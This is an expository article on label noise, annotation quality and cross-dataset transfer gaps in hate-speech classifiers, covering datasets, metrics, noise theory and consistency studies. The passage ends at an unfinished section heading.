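# Label noise and annotation quality as an explanation for why hate-speech classifiers fail on new datasets

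## What happens when a hate-speech classifier meets a second dataset

A hate-speech classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a comment attacks people for their race, religion, sex or a similar trait. Researchers train it on thousands of comments that people have labelled, then test it on comments held back from the same collection, where it often scores well. When they test it on a collection that another team gathered and labelled, the score usually falls, sometimes to little better than guessing. This drop also matters outside research, because no platform's live feed looks exactly like the dataset a classifier learned from.

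Researchers disagree about why hate-speech classifiers do worse on new datasets. One possible explanation is that annotators mislabelled many comments, or marked as hate things like attacks on a political party, which many readers would consider harsh political speech. If so, the classifier learns one team's mistakes and then loses points when tested on data with another team's mistakes. Comparing this explanation with others requires some knowledge of how people make these datasets and what the scores measure.

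### How a team builds a dataset

Hateful posts are rare. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) repeats the common assumption that they make up about 1% of what people share on social media, so a team that labelled posts at random would spend nearly all its money on harmless ones. Teams therefore collect posts from places where they expect to find hate. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found that 73 relied on keyword or hashtag searches, 26 on comments received by particular pages, forums or accounts, and 25 on posts by particular users. Many teams combined methods. The posts in 70 of the 135 datasets came from Twitter, now X.

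Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built the dataset for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* in the usual way. They searched Twitter for words and phrases that internet users had reported as hateful to the site Hatebase. The search led them to 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets, and from these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained one of the terms. They defined hate speech as, roughly, language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. Then they hired workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower to sort each tweet into hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. They told the workers that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful. At least three workers read each tweet, and the team gave it the label that a majority chose. They dropped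 tweets without a majority, which left 24,802.

The workers often disagreed about those labels. A majority called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but the workers were unanimous on only 1.3%, so about three in four "hate" labels had at least one dissenter, compared with about three in ten for the other two labels. A classifier trained on the majority labels treats a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one.

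For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) searched Twitter by hand for slurs and terms about minorities, noted which words and prolific users kept turning up, and used these to collect 136,052 tweets. One of their search terms was the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants drew sexist remarks. They defined hate speech with a list of eleven criteria instead of a short definition. A tweet qualifies if, for example, it uses a slur, criticises a minority without a well-founded argument, or defends xenophobia. The two researchers labelled 16,914 tweets themselves, and one outside reviewer, a 25-year-old woman studying gender studies, checked their labels. Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements, and 98% of her changes relabelled a tweet as neither sexist nor racist. For instance, the researchers had labelled a complaint about some horrible lemon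 tarts on the show as sexist, and she had not.

Wang and colleagues found that 48 of the 135 datasets used a simple majority rule to settle disagreements between annotators. Teams brought in extra annotators for 27 datasets, held meetings for eight, and threw out the disputed comments for nine. The count of 48 may well be low, since many teams describe their procedure only briefly. For 69 datasets, Wang and colleagues found no clear report of any quality check. Twenty-three datasets had no definition of what the annotators were meant to find. More than half had no information about who the annotators were, and only three had any on their political leanings, which makes it hard to check whether politics shaped the labels.

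### Six datasets that keep coming back

Most research on transfer uses the same few datasets. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) compared twelve lines of work, ten of which used Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Besides that dataset and Davidson's, four others recur. Founta is a large Twitter collection from 2018. HatEval comes from a 2019 research contest on hate against women and immigrants. HateXplain, from 2021, combines tweets with posts from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, and includes the annotators' reasons for their labels. The smallest is a 2017 set of Fox News reader comments.

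| Dataset | Source | Size | Labels | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | 16,914 tweets | sexist (3,383), racist (1,972), neither (11,559) | the two researchers, one outside reviewer |
| Davidson | Twitter | 24,802 tweets | hate speech (5%), offensive (76%), neither (17%) | three or more crowd workers per tweet |
| Founta | Twitter | 99,996 tweets | hateful (4,965), abusive (27,150), normal (53,851), spam (14,030) | crowd workers |
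| HatEval | Twitter | 19,600 tweets, English and Spanish | hateful or not; 3,783 hateful among 9,000 English training tweets | experts and crowd workers |
| HateXplain | Twitter, Gab | 20,148 posts | hate, offensive, neither | three per post |
| Fox News comments | Fox News | 1,528 comments | hateful (28%) or not | native speakers |

The dataset sizes are uncertain. Antypas and Camacho-Collados, for example, give 80,000 tweets for Founta. Waseem and Hovy published only tweet identifiers, so later teams had to download the texts again, after users or Twitter had removed some of them. One team recovered 14,949 tweets in late 2018, and another got 11,112, including only 17 of the 1,972 racist ones. Two experiments "on Waseem and Hovy" may therefore have trained on rather different data.

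### What the scores measure

Most studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are labelled as hate, and recall is the share of comments labelled as hate that the classifier flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61 on hate speech, which gives an F1 of 0.51. But its overall F1 was 0.90, because most tweets in the dataset were offensive or harmless and it classified those well. Many researchers therefore prefer macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

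ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose it scores two hateful comments 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.2. The hateful comment scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Unlike F1, AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a comment or on the proportion of hateful comments in the dataset. It also does not show which threshold a moderator should use.

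Raw agreement between annotators is misleadingly high when hate is rare. If two people each mark 10 of 100 comments as hateful but only five of those are the same, they agree on 90 comments. But two people marking 10% of comments at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement, giving (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and works for any number of annotators.

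CrowdFlower reported 92% agreement for Davidson's tweets, but this is a plain percentage and cannot be compared with Waseem and Hovy's kappa of 0.84. Their kappa was probably higher because the reviewer checked existing labels instead of labeling the tweets from scratch.

### How far the scores fall

In a cross-dataset evaluation, researchers train a classifier on one labelled dataset, the source, and test it on another, the target. The transfer gap is the classifier's score on the source's own test set minus its score on the target. Because each dataset has its own labels, researchers must first choose how to merge them into two classes. Several early studies counted everything abusive as positive, so they measured transfer for abuse in general more than for hate speech in the narrow sense.

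Karan and Šnajder (2018), in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of nine English datasets and tested each one on all nine. F1 often fell by more than half when the test data came from a different dataset. A model trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 0.74 on that dataset, 0.35 on Fox News comments and about 0.2 on Wikipedia comments. More training data did not prevent the drop. A model trained on over 140,000 Wikipedia comments scored 0.13 on Fox News, while one trained on about 1,200 Fox News comments scored 0.49. Even 0.49 is modest, because 28% of the Fox News comments are hateful and flagging every comment would score about 0.44. Karan and Šnajder attributed the drops to differences in the type of abuse and in dataset size, and noted that their experiment did not separate the two.

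A year later, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, repeated the test with BERT, which Google had released in 2018 and which was then about the best language model available. They used four Twitter datasets, the fourth being OLID, a set of 14,100 tweets labelled as offensive or not. Each row below is a training set, each column is a test set, and the numbers are macro-F1 scores.

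| Trained on | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The transfer gap is largest, at 0.35, when a model trained on Waseem and Hovy is tested on Davidson, and falls to 0.02 from Davidson to Founta. From OLID to Founta it is negative, meaning the model scored higher on Founta than on its own test data. The gap therefore depends partly on how easy the target dataset is, and Founta's abusive tweets are easy to spot. The OLID model marked 97% of them as offensive. It is often fairer to compare a transferred model with one trained on the target dataset, but the Waseem and Hovy model does badly on every target by that standard too. Missing tweets help explain this, because its training copy had only 17 racist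 examples left and the model learned almost nothing except sexism.

Datasets with a larger share of abusive posts are not always better for training. Swamy and colleagues concluded that a larger share helps, but Yin and Zubiaga cite work in which the datasets with the least abuse transferred best.

Some of the gap in the early literature came from inflated scores on the original dataset. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete re-ran two systems with published F1 scores of 93 and 94 out of 100 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Both had let information from the test tweets leak into training. One team had built its word features from the whole dataset before splitting it. The other had copied each hateful tweet three times before splitting, so copies of the same tweet appeared in both the training and test sets. With the errors fixed, macro-F1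 on the original dataset dropped to 73 and 80. Both models scored about 47 on HatEval, so the true gaps were 26 and 32 points, not the more than 45 that the published scores implied. The gap was still large and fell almost entirely on hateful tweets, since the models found only about 13% of those in HatEval. Arango and colleagues blamed much of this on a few prolific users who had written most of the hateful tweets in the training data.

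Newer work still finds the problem. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, a study of ways to repair such drops, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) also tested BERT without any repair, training it on one of Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain and testing it on another. Over the six possible pairings, the AUC on the target dataset averaged 0.672 and ranged from 0.612 to 0.704. At that average, BERT ranks a hateful comment above a harmless one about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. The Davidson scores partly measure how well BERT detects offensive language, because Shubeli and colleagues counted a tweet as hate if most workers had called it offensive and at least one had called it hateful, and such tweets make up 70% of the hate class.

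Four explanations could account for these drops, and more than one may be true. The simplest is label noise, in which annotators broke their dataset's own rules, through haste or by mistaking partisan criticism (hostile remarks about a party, its politicians or its voters) for hate, and the classifier learned their errors. Rule difference means that the datasets define hate differently, so a model that has correctly learned to label a crude sexist remark as hate will score lower on a dataset whose guidelines class it as merely offensive. Text difference means that the comments themselves differ, so a model trained on arguments about a cooking show has learned little about classifying comments on immigration, however well both teams labelled. View difference means that people given the same comment and rules can still honestly disagree about whether it is hateful, so each dataset reflects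 the opinions of the people who labelled it.

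## How wrong labels lower a score, and when they open a gap between datasets

A wrong label in the test set makes a correct answer count as a mistake, and one in the training set gives the classifier a false example to learn from. Both usually lower the score. But a transfer gap is the difference between a classifier's scores on the source and target datasets, so label errors widen it only if they lower the target score more than the source score.

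It also matters whether the errors follow a pattern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists, distinguishes random errors, which push labels in no consistent direction, from systematic errors, which distort them in a predictable way. For example, an annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button makes random errors, while annotators who mark every comment with a certain swear word as hate, against their guidelines, make systematic ones.

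### Errors in the test labels

Suppose a classifier is right about a share *a* of comments, and annotators have randomly flipped a share *e* of the test labels between hate and not hate. The classifier gets credit when it and the label are both right. It also gets credit when both are wrong, because with only two classes two wrong answers match. So:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82 when 10% of the test labels are wrong at random. A perfect classifier scores 0.90. The loss is e(2a − 1), where a is the true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels, so good classifiers lose more than poor ones, and a classifier that guesses with an accuracy of 0.50 loses nothing. Random noise therefore makes classifiers look more alike than they are. With 10% of the labels wrong, true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 become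 measured accuracies of 0.82 and 0.74.

This formula assumes that the annotators' errors are independent of the classifier's. If both tend to miss sarcasm, say, the classifier gets credit for repeating the annotators' mistakes. With the same 10% error rates, its measured accuracy could range from 0.80, if the two never err on the same comment, to 1.00, if they always do. Checks of real labels seldom catch shared mistakes. For example, in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two reviewers re-read 597 HateXplain posts that a classifier seemed to have misclassified and found problems with 335 of the labels, but they did not re-read the posts on which the classifier and the label agreed.

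Noise does the most harm when hate is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are hateful, and annotators label all 50 correctly but wrongly mark 5% of the other 950 as hate. That adds 47.5 false labels on average, so nearly half of the 97.5 comments labelled as hate are harmless. A perfect classifier flags only the 50 hateful comments. Measured against these labels, its precision is 1, but its recall is 50 ÷ 97.5, or 0.51, and its F1 is 0.68. Its AUC drops to about 0.76, because it scores the mislabelled harmless comments no higher, on average, than the other harmless ones. Its accuracy is still 95%, so a team that reported only accuracy would hardly notice the problem.

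If 500 of the 1,000 comments were hateful, the same 5% error rate would produce only 25 false labels, and the perfect classifier's F1 would be 0.98. Two equally careful teams can therefore produce test sets with very different maximum scores because one collected more hate. The share of hate varies nearly this much between real datasets, and is about eight times as high in HatEval's English training tweets as in Davidson's dataset.

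Majority voting removes many random errors. If three annotators each independently mislabel 10% of comments, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But it doesn't correct mistakes that all three share, such as a misreading of the guidelines. So the errors that remain after a majority vote are more likely to be systematic than a single annotator's errors.

### Errors in the training labels

A classifier can learn the right rule from partly wrong labels because it learns from many similar comments at once. If annotators randomly mislabel 20 of 100 hateful comments that use nearly the same phrase, the other 80 are still labeled as hate, and a classifier that picks the more likely label will flag comments with that phrase.

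Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out when label errors leave the best classifier unchanged. Let *p* be the probability that a comment with a given text is hateful. If annotators mislabel a share *e* of hateful comments and the same share of non-hateful ones, the probability that the comment carries a hate label is (1 − 2e)p + e. With e = 0.2, a *p* of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and a *p* of 0.3 becomes 0.38, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. The probabilities move towards 0.5 but none crosses it, so the best classifier for the noisy labels flags the same comments as the best classifier for the correct ones.

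When annotators mislabel one class more often than the other, the classifier's threshold shifts. Suppose they miss 30% of hateful comments but never mark a harmless one as hate. A comment with probability *p* of being hateful then gets a hate label with probability 0.7*p*, which exceeds one half only when *p* is above 0.71. A classifier trained on these labels flags too few comments, and researchers can correct this by lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.35. Natarajan and colleagues built such corrections into training and reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted. These results assume enough training data. With a few thousand comments, random noise still lowers accuracy somewhat, and a large neural network may memorise some of the wrong labels.

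The result also requires that the chance of an error depend only on whether the comment is hateful, not on its wording. Suppose annotators label as hate 80% of the harmless comments that insult a political party, but almost no other harmless comments. The best way to predict their labels is to flag insults to parties. A classifier that does this has learned its training data correctly, and changing its threshold can't correct this error without also affecting other comments. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that methods for handling label noise often assume random flips, or flips that depend only on the class, because researchers understand little about how people make annotation errors.

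In experiments, too, random label errors did less harm to BERT than errors made by automatic rules. Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, replaced 70% of the training labels in one dataset with random wrong ones, and BERT's accuracy dropped by only about 10%. That is possible only with several classes, where the right label can remain the most common one. If the only classes were hate and not hate, flipping more than half of the labels would teach the model to give the opposite answer. BERT did much worse with weak supervision, in which automatic rules assign the labels. On a set of texts in Hausa, a West African language, with about half the labels wrong in this way, its accuracy fell by up to 35%.

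The clearest comparison comes from online shopping. For *AlleNoise*, Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) collected 502,310 product titles from the Polish marketplace Allegro. Of these, 15% were originally listed in the wrong category, and experts had supplied the right one. They trained the same multilingual relative of BERT on several versions of the labels and always tested it on correct ones.

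| Training labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All correct | 74.85 |
| 15% moved to a random category | 71.97 |
| 15% moved to a category that a classifier often confuses with the right one | 70.75 |
| 15% wrong through real listing mistakes | 63.71 |

At the same error rate, real mistakes lowered the score by about 11 points and random ones by about three. Swapping categories that are easy to confuse also did much less damage than the real mistakes, which depended on the particular product as well as its category. Safety shoes, for instance, were often labelled as ankle boots. The classifier also repeated up to 70% of the real mistakes on products it had not trained on, and almost none of the random ones. Nine methods designed to cope with noisy labels barely helped against the real mistakes, and some made the results worse. Hate-speech datasets have two or three classes instead of 5,692,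 so the losses may differ in size, but nothing about the mechanism is specific to shopping.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found a smaller difference with a model that sorts customer messages. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when they randomly changed 20% of the training labels, and by 7.4 points when they changed 20% to the option most easily confused with the right one. They ran each test only once, and they chose the confusable options by looking at the test data, which may exaggerate the difference.

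Hate-speech annotators also disagree more about some labels than others. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that 42.6% of the disagreement in HateXplain is over whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. If disagreement were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, that share would be a third. Annotators also disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts but only 35.5% of normal ones. We can't tell from these figures whether the annotators made mistakes or had different opinions, but the pattern makes purely random flips an unlikely model of hate-speech labels.

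### When the errors produce a transfer gap

Random noise lowers the score on the source test set too. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 0.90 on both datasets, and 10% of the test labels in each are randomly flipped. It scores 0.82 on both, so there is no gap. If only the target is noisy, the gap is 0.08. If only the source is noisy, the gap is −0.08, and the classifier seems to do better on unfamiliar data.

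Equal random label noise in both datasets makes a real accuracy gap look smaller. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 0.90 on the source and 0.70 on the target. If 10% of the labels in each test set are flipped at random, it scores 0.82 and 0.66, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16. The effect on F1 is less predictable, because the same rate of labeling errors lowers F1 more where hate is rarer. Moving from a dataset that is half hateful to one that is 5% hateful can lower F1 even if the classifier is perfect and both annotation teams are equally careful.

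Random errors in a dataset's test labels limit the score of every classifier, including one trained on that dataset, so that classifier's score can help show whether noisy test labels explain a gap. The largest gap that Swamy and colleagues found was from Waseem and Hovy's tweets to Davidson's. BERT trained on Davidson's tweets scored 0.94 on Davidson's test set, which would have been impossible if random errors had made the test labels unpredictable. Random errors didn't ruin the training of the transferred model either, because it scored 0.88 on Waseem and Hovy's test set. Random noise can therefore explain very little of that gap.

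Random noise in the training labels might still do more harm on unfamiliar text than on familiar text, for example if a classifier that memorises some wrong labels learns the general rule less well. Khan and Misri could not test this because all their test messages came from the same generator as the training messages.

Systematic errors behave differently, because the source's test set contains them as well. When a team splits one labelled collection into training and test sets, both share the annotators' habits. A classifier that learns a habit gains points for it on the source and loses points on a target without it. In the Allegro data, if the team scored against the original listings, a classifier that repeated 70% of the listing mistakes would get credit for wrong answers on about a tenth of all products. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) showed that,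 for language data in general, machine learning can tolerate a lot of disagreement between annotators if it looks like random noise. But a classifier learns patterned disagreement along with the real patterns, and its scores then look better than they should. The paper argued against the common belief that a kappa of 0.8 guarantees usable data, since kappa measures how much annotators disagree and not whether the disagreement has a pattern.

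Different definitions of hate can open a large gap between datasets even when no label is careless. Suppose two datasets contain the same comments, of which 100 attack an ethnic or religious group, 100 attack a political party and the rest are harmless. Dataset A labels both kinds of attack as hate, and dataset B labels only the attacks on ethnic or religious groups. A classifier that has learned A perfectly scores an F1 of 1 on A. On B it flags all 200 attacks, of which 100 count as hate, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. The transfer gap is 0.33. A classifier that has learned B perfectly also scores 0.67 on A, but with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. If classifiers flag too much when transferred in one direction and too little in the other, that is a sign that one team's definition of hate is broader in practice.

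We can't tell from the scores why A's labels are broader, because systematic noise, a difference in rules and a difference in views would all produce the same F1 of 0.67. Whether partisan comments ought to count as hate is a separate dispute that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

### A mathematical limit on the loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on a new dataset. Leaving out a term that shrinks as researchers collect more text, it is:

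target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Error here means the share of comments on which the classifier and the dataset's labels differ. The divergence measures how different the two sets of texts are, and computing it requires no labels. Any two classifiers of a given type may disagree more often on one set of comments than on the other. The divergence is twice the largest such difference between source and target comments, over all pairs of classifiers of that type. Researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. The easier they are to tell apart, the greater the divergence.

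The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any classifier of the given type can have on the two datasets. If two teams label the same kind of comment in opposite ways, no classifier can match both, and λ is large.

The proof compares the trained classifier with this best joint classifier. On the target, the trained classifier's error is at most the joint classifier's error plus the share of comments on which the two disagree. By the definition of divergence, that share exceeds their share of disagreements on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the share there is at most the sum of their source errors. The trained classifier's target error is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of the joint classifier's errors on both datasets.

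In the example of the 200 attacks, suppose A and B both consist of those 200 comments and nothing else. The divergence is then zero, and so is the trained classifier's error on A. Every classifier must contradict either A or B on each of the 100 partisan comments, so λ is 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5. The limit is therefore also 0.5, and the classifier does get half of B's labels wrong, a loss that comes entirely from λ. If the two teams had instead agreed on every label but collected comments from different platforms, λ could be close to zero, and the divergence would account for any loss the limit allows.

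The formula separates the influence of the labels from that of the text, but it does not measure how much of an actual gap comes from either. It gives only a maximum, and the true loss may be far lower. Estimating λ takes labelled target comments, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that a team with enough of these would not need to transfer a classifier at all. They tested their theory on Amazon reviews, training on reviews of one kind of product and testing on clothing, and left λ out because they judged it negligible. That was reasonable, since "great" is praise for both a book and a coat. They also expected labelling differences to be small in practice, which is a much less safe assumption for hate speech. Even for the reviews, the divergence between clothing and books or DVDs made the maximum too high to be a useful guide to the actual error. The formula did predict the general pattern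 that training on more distant products gave worse results.

λ also mixes kinds of label trouble that affect the transfer gap differently. If both datasets have 10% of their labels flipped at random, even the best joint classifier is wrong on 10% of each, so λ is 0.20 although these errors cause no gap. And because the formula counts plain errors, it says little about rare hate. Where 5% of comments are hateful, a classifier that flags nothing has an error of only 5%. To find out how much two teams' labelling differs, someone has to label the same comments under both sets of rules.

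### Scoring against individual people

The calculations so far treat each comment as having one correct label. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked how well a classifier does when each annotator's own opinion counts as correct. They used 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Four to ten people had judged whether each comment was toxic, a broader category than hate speech.

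They first had to separate opinions from slips. An annotator's "primary label" is the one that person would choose most often if they judged the same comment many times, and any other answer counts as a slip. In the Jigsaw data, people rated a comment they had already rated 100,696 times, so the team could measure how often they contradicted themselves. If an annotator slips with probability *q*, two of their answers to the same comment differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Among comments where 55% to 60% of annotators chose the same label, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a *q* of 17.6%. The average over the dataset was 12.2%. The team then removed the estimated slips and scored classifiers against the remaining opinions.

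An imaginary perfect classifier that always gives the majority's answer scores 1 on every metric against majority labels. Against individual opinions, its AUC was 0.734, its precision 0.774 and its recall 0.494. The recall is low because many judgements of "toxic" come from a minority of annotators on comments that most people found acceptable. Measured against individual opinions instead of majority labels, a real classifier's AUC dropped from 0.973 to 0.726 and its recall from 0.827 to 0.499, so it was already close to the best possible result. The same method lowered scores by only a few points for tasks with clearer answers. For example, a perfect classifier of everyday images agreed with 91.1% of individual judgements.

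The results also give a rough idea of how much of this disagreement is random. The perfect classifier's AUC was 0.697 before removing slips and 0.734 after, or 0.806 with a second way of estimating slips that does not need repeated judgements. Depending on the method, then, slips explain between about an eighth and just over a third of the drop from 1, and lasting differences of opinion explain the rest. Gordon and colleagues could check their method against only 2,662 cases where someone had judged the same comment at least three times. In those cases, their correction brought the AUC about a third of the way towards the value that the repeated judgements implied.

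Gordon and colleagues did not test transfer, and disagreement of this kind need not cause a gap. Suppose 60% of people consider a comment toxic, and two teams each ask three people chosen at random from the same population. Each team's majority will label it toxic about 65% of the time, so the two teams will give it different labels about 46% of the time, although nobody has made a mistake. As long as both teams draw on the same population, this variation behaves like random noise and lowers the score on the source's own test set as well as on the new dataset. A gap opens when one team's annotators tend to see hate where the other's do not.

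## First view: many labels are simply wrong

People who blame the labels think hate-speech classifiers do badly on new datasets mainly because annotators mislabel many comments. In their account, annotators decide quickly, read comments out of context, apply a short definition to hard cases and often disagree.

Jaf and Barakat (2024) hold a version of this view in *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*. They took ten public datasets, cut each down to equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, trained BERT on one and tested it on the other nine. They reported weighted F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores weighted by class size. The model trained on 4,696 posts from Gab, one of the smaller datasets, had the highest average, 0.656, and the model trained on 50,526 tweets from a dataset by Gomez and colleagues had the lowest, 0.363. Jaf and Barakat concluded that the quality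 of a dataset's content matters more than its size.

They did not re-read any labels, though. They counted how often 1,523 terms from Hatebase appeared in the hateful and the harmless posts of each dataset. In the Gomez tweets, the terms were equally common in both classes, which they took to mean that BERT had no pattern to learn. Wrong labels could cause this, but so could the images in those tweets, which were not part of BERT's input. A coding error is also possible, because one of their tables lists 112,787 hateful and 25,263 harmless tweets for this dataset and another lists the reverse. The model trained on it scored 0.253 and 0.292 on two of the other datasets, below the 0.333 that giving every post the same label would score on balanced data. A model trained with the two labels swapped would also score below 0.333.

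Better evidence comes from people who labelled the same comments twice or checked other people's labels.

### Early evidence from disagreement

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared labels from amateur crowd workers with labels from feminist and anti-racist activists. The amateurs were more likely to call a tweet hate speech, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels scored better. This suggested that the crowd labels were the problem. But the activists may also have labelled more consistently, which would make their labels easier for a classifier to learn whether or not they were correct.

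For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues searched Twitter for ten German hashtags that people could use to insult refugees, and kept 541 tweets. Two of six researchers labelled each tweet. They knew the published definitions of hate speech, yet their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.38. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 when some uncertainty is acceptable.

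Ross and colleagues then asked 56 people to judge 20 tweets each. Twitter's rule against hateful conduct appeared above every tweet for 25 of them, while the other 31 saw no definition. Agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. But those who saw the rule wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% for the others. Ross and colleagues concluded that annotators need much clearer guidelines, and that hate may not be a yes-or-no matter.

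Low agreement shows that a single person's label is unreliable, but not that it is wrong. The two groups ranked the tweets almost identically, with a correlation of 0.895 between the shares of people in each group who called a tweet hate speech. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable an average is from the reliability of one judge. With an alpha of 0.2, it gives about 0.43 for three people and 0.86 for 25. Most datasets use about three annotators per comment, so another three people would often have produced a different label. This supports the view that the labels are noisy, but it doesn't show whether the annotators broke the rules or read the tweets differently.

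### Comparing each tweet with its nearest neighbour

In *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020) looked for bad labels in three datasets without re-reading every tweet. They first trained five classifiers on each dataset: logistic regression, naive Bayes and three neural networks. Each classifier trained on four fifths of the tweets and predicted labels for the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths so that every tweet got five predictions from models that had not trained on it. They called a tweet contentious if three or more of those predictions contradicted its label.

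A contentious tweet may be hard to classify rather than mislabelled, for instance because it uses rare words. They therefore searched the same dataset for the tweet with the most similar wording, measured by the overlap in tf-idf weights. These weights count a tweet's words but give less weight to words that are common throughout the dataset. If the most similar tweet had a different label, they flagged a possible inconsistency. In their example, one tweet calls someone a sexist name and is labelled "hate", while the most similar tweet uses the same name to tell someone not to be one and is labelled "offensive".

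Their matrices contain 1,032 flagged tweets from a 13,202-tweet version of Waseem's data (7.8% of the dataset), 1,288 from Davidson's (5.2%) and 10,233 from Founta's (10.2%). The table gives the main results for each label, leaving out the 66 contentious tweets that Waseem's data labelled racist or both racist and sexist. The last column shows the chance that a tweet picked at random from the dataset has the label in the fourth column.

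| Dataset | Label of contentious tweet | Contentious tweets | Most common different label of neighbour | Share of all tweets with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | sexism | 1,420 | neither: 754 (53%) | 74% |
| Waseem | neither | 442 | sexism: 222 (50%) | 25% |
| Davidson | hate | 934 | offensive: 760 (81%) | 77% |
| Davidson | offensive | 471 | neither: 105 (22%) | 17% |
| Davidson | neither | 372 | offensive: 282 (76%) | 77% |
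| Founta | hate | 3,112 | abusive: 1,547 (50%) | 27% |
| Founta | abusive | 1,705 | normal: 758 (44%) | 54% |
| Founta | normal | 3,193 | abusive: 1,062 (33%) | 27% |
| Founta | spam | 4,789 | normal: 3,170 (66%) | 54% |

The nearest-neighbour results for the three datasets are weaker evidence of wrong labels than they first seem. In Davidson's data, four out of five contentious hate tweets most resemble a tweet labelled merely offensive, but 77% of all the tweets are offensive, so a neighbour picked at random would give nearly the same result. In Waseem's data, sexist tweets have a "neither" neighbour less often than expected by chance. Davidson's labels may even be somewhat consistent, since 14% of the contentious hate tweets have another hate tweet as their neighbour, while hate tweets make up only 6% of the dataset.

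Some rows do exceed chance. Half of Founta's contentious hate tweets have an abusive neighbour, though only 27% of the dataset is abusive. However, hateful and abusive tweets share many swear words, so a search that matches words would often pair them even if every label were right. The method's two steps also overlap, because all five classifiers judge a tweet by its wording and two of them use the same tf-idf weights as the search. A tweet worded like another class will mislead the classifiers, and its nearest neighbour will often belong to that class. Awal and colleagues needed to run the same search on the tweets the classifiers got right to separate bad labels from hard tweets, but they reported no such comparison. Also, 4,194 of the 10,233 flagged Founta tweets are mix-ups between spam and normal tweets, which have nothing to do with hate.

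The retweets in Founta are much better evidence, because Awal and colleagues found copies of the same text with different labels. One retweet, which argues, with a swear word, for hiring trans boys to play trans boys, is labelled "hate" in one copy and "normal" in the other. Another, in which a user complains about being annoying, is labelled "normal" in one copy and "abusive" in the other. The text and the guidelines are the same for both copies, so neither can explain the difference. Awal and colleagues suspected that different people had labelled the copies. They found that more than 10% of Founta's tweets are retweets and that most of these have inconsistent labels, which would mean over 5,000 tweets. A classifier gives identical texts the same answer, so it must disagree with at least one label in every mismatched pair.

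Even here, the count doesn't show how many labels break the rules. The first example is hard to defend as hate speech under any common definition, but two panels could vote differently on a borderline insult even if both followed their instructions.

### Audits that re-read the comments

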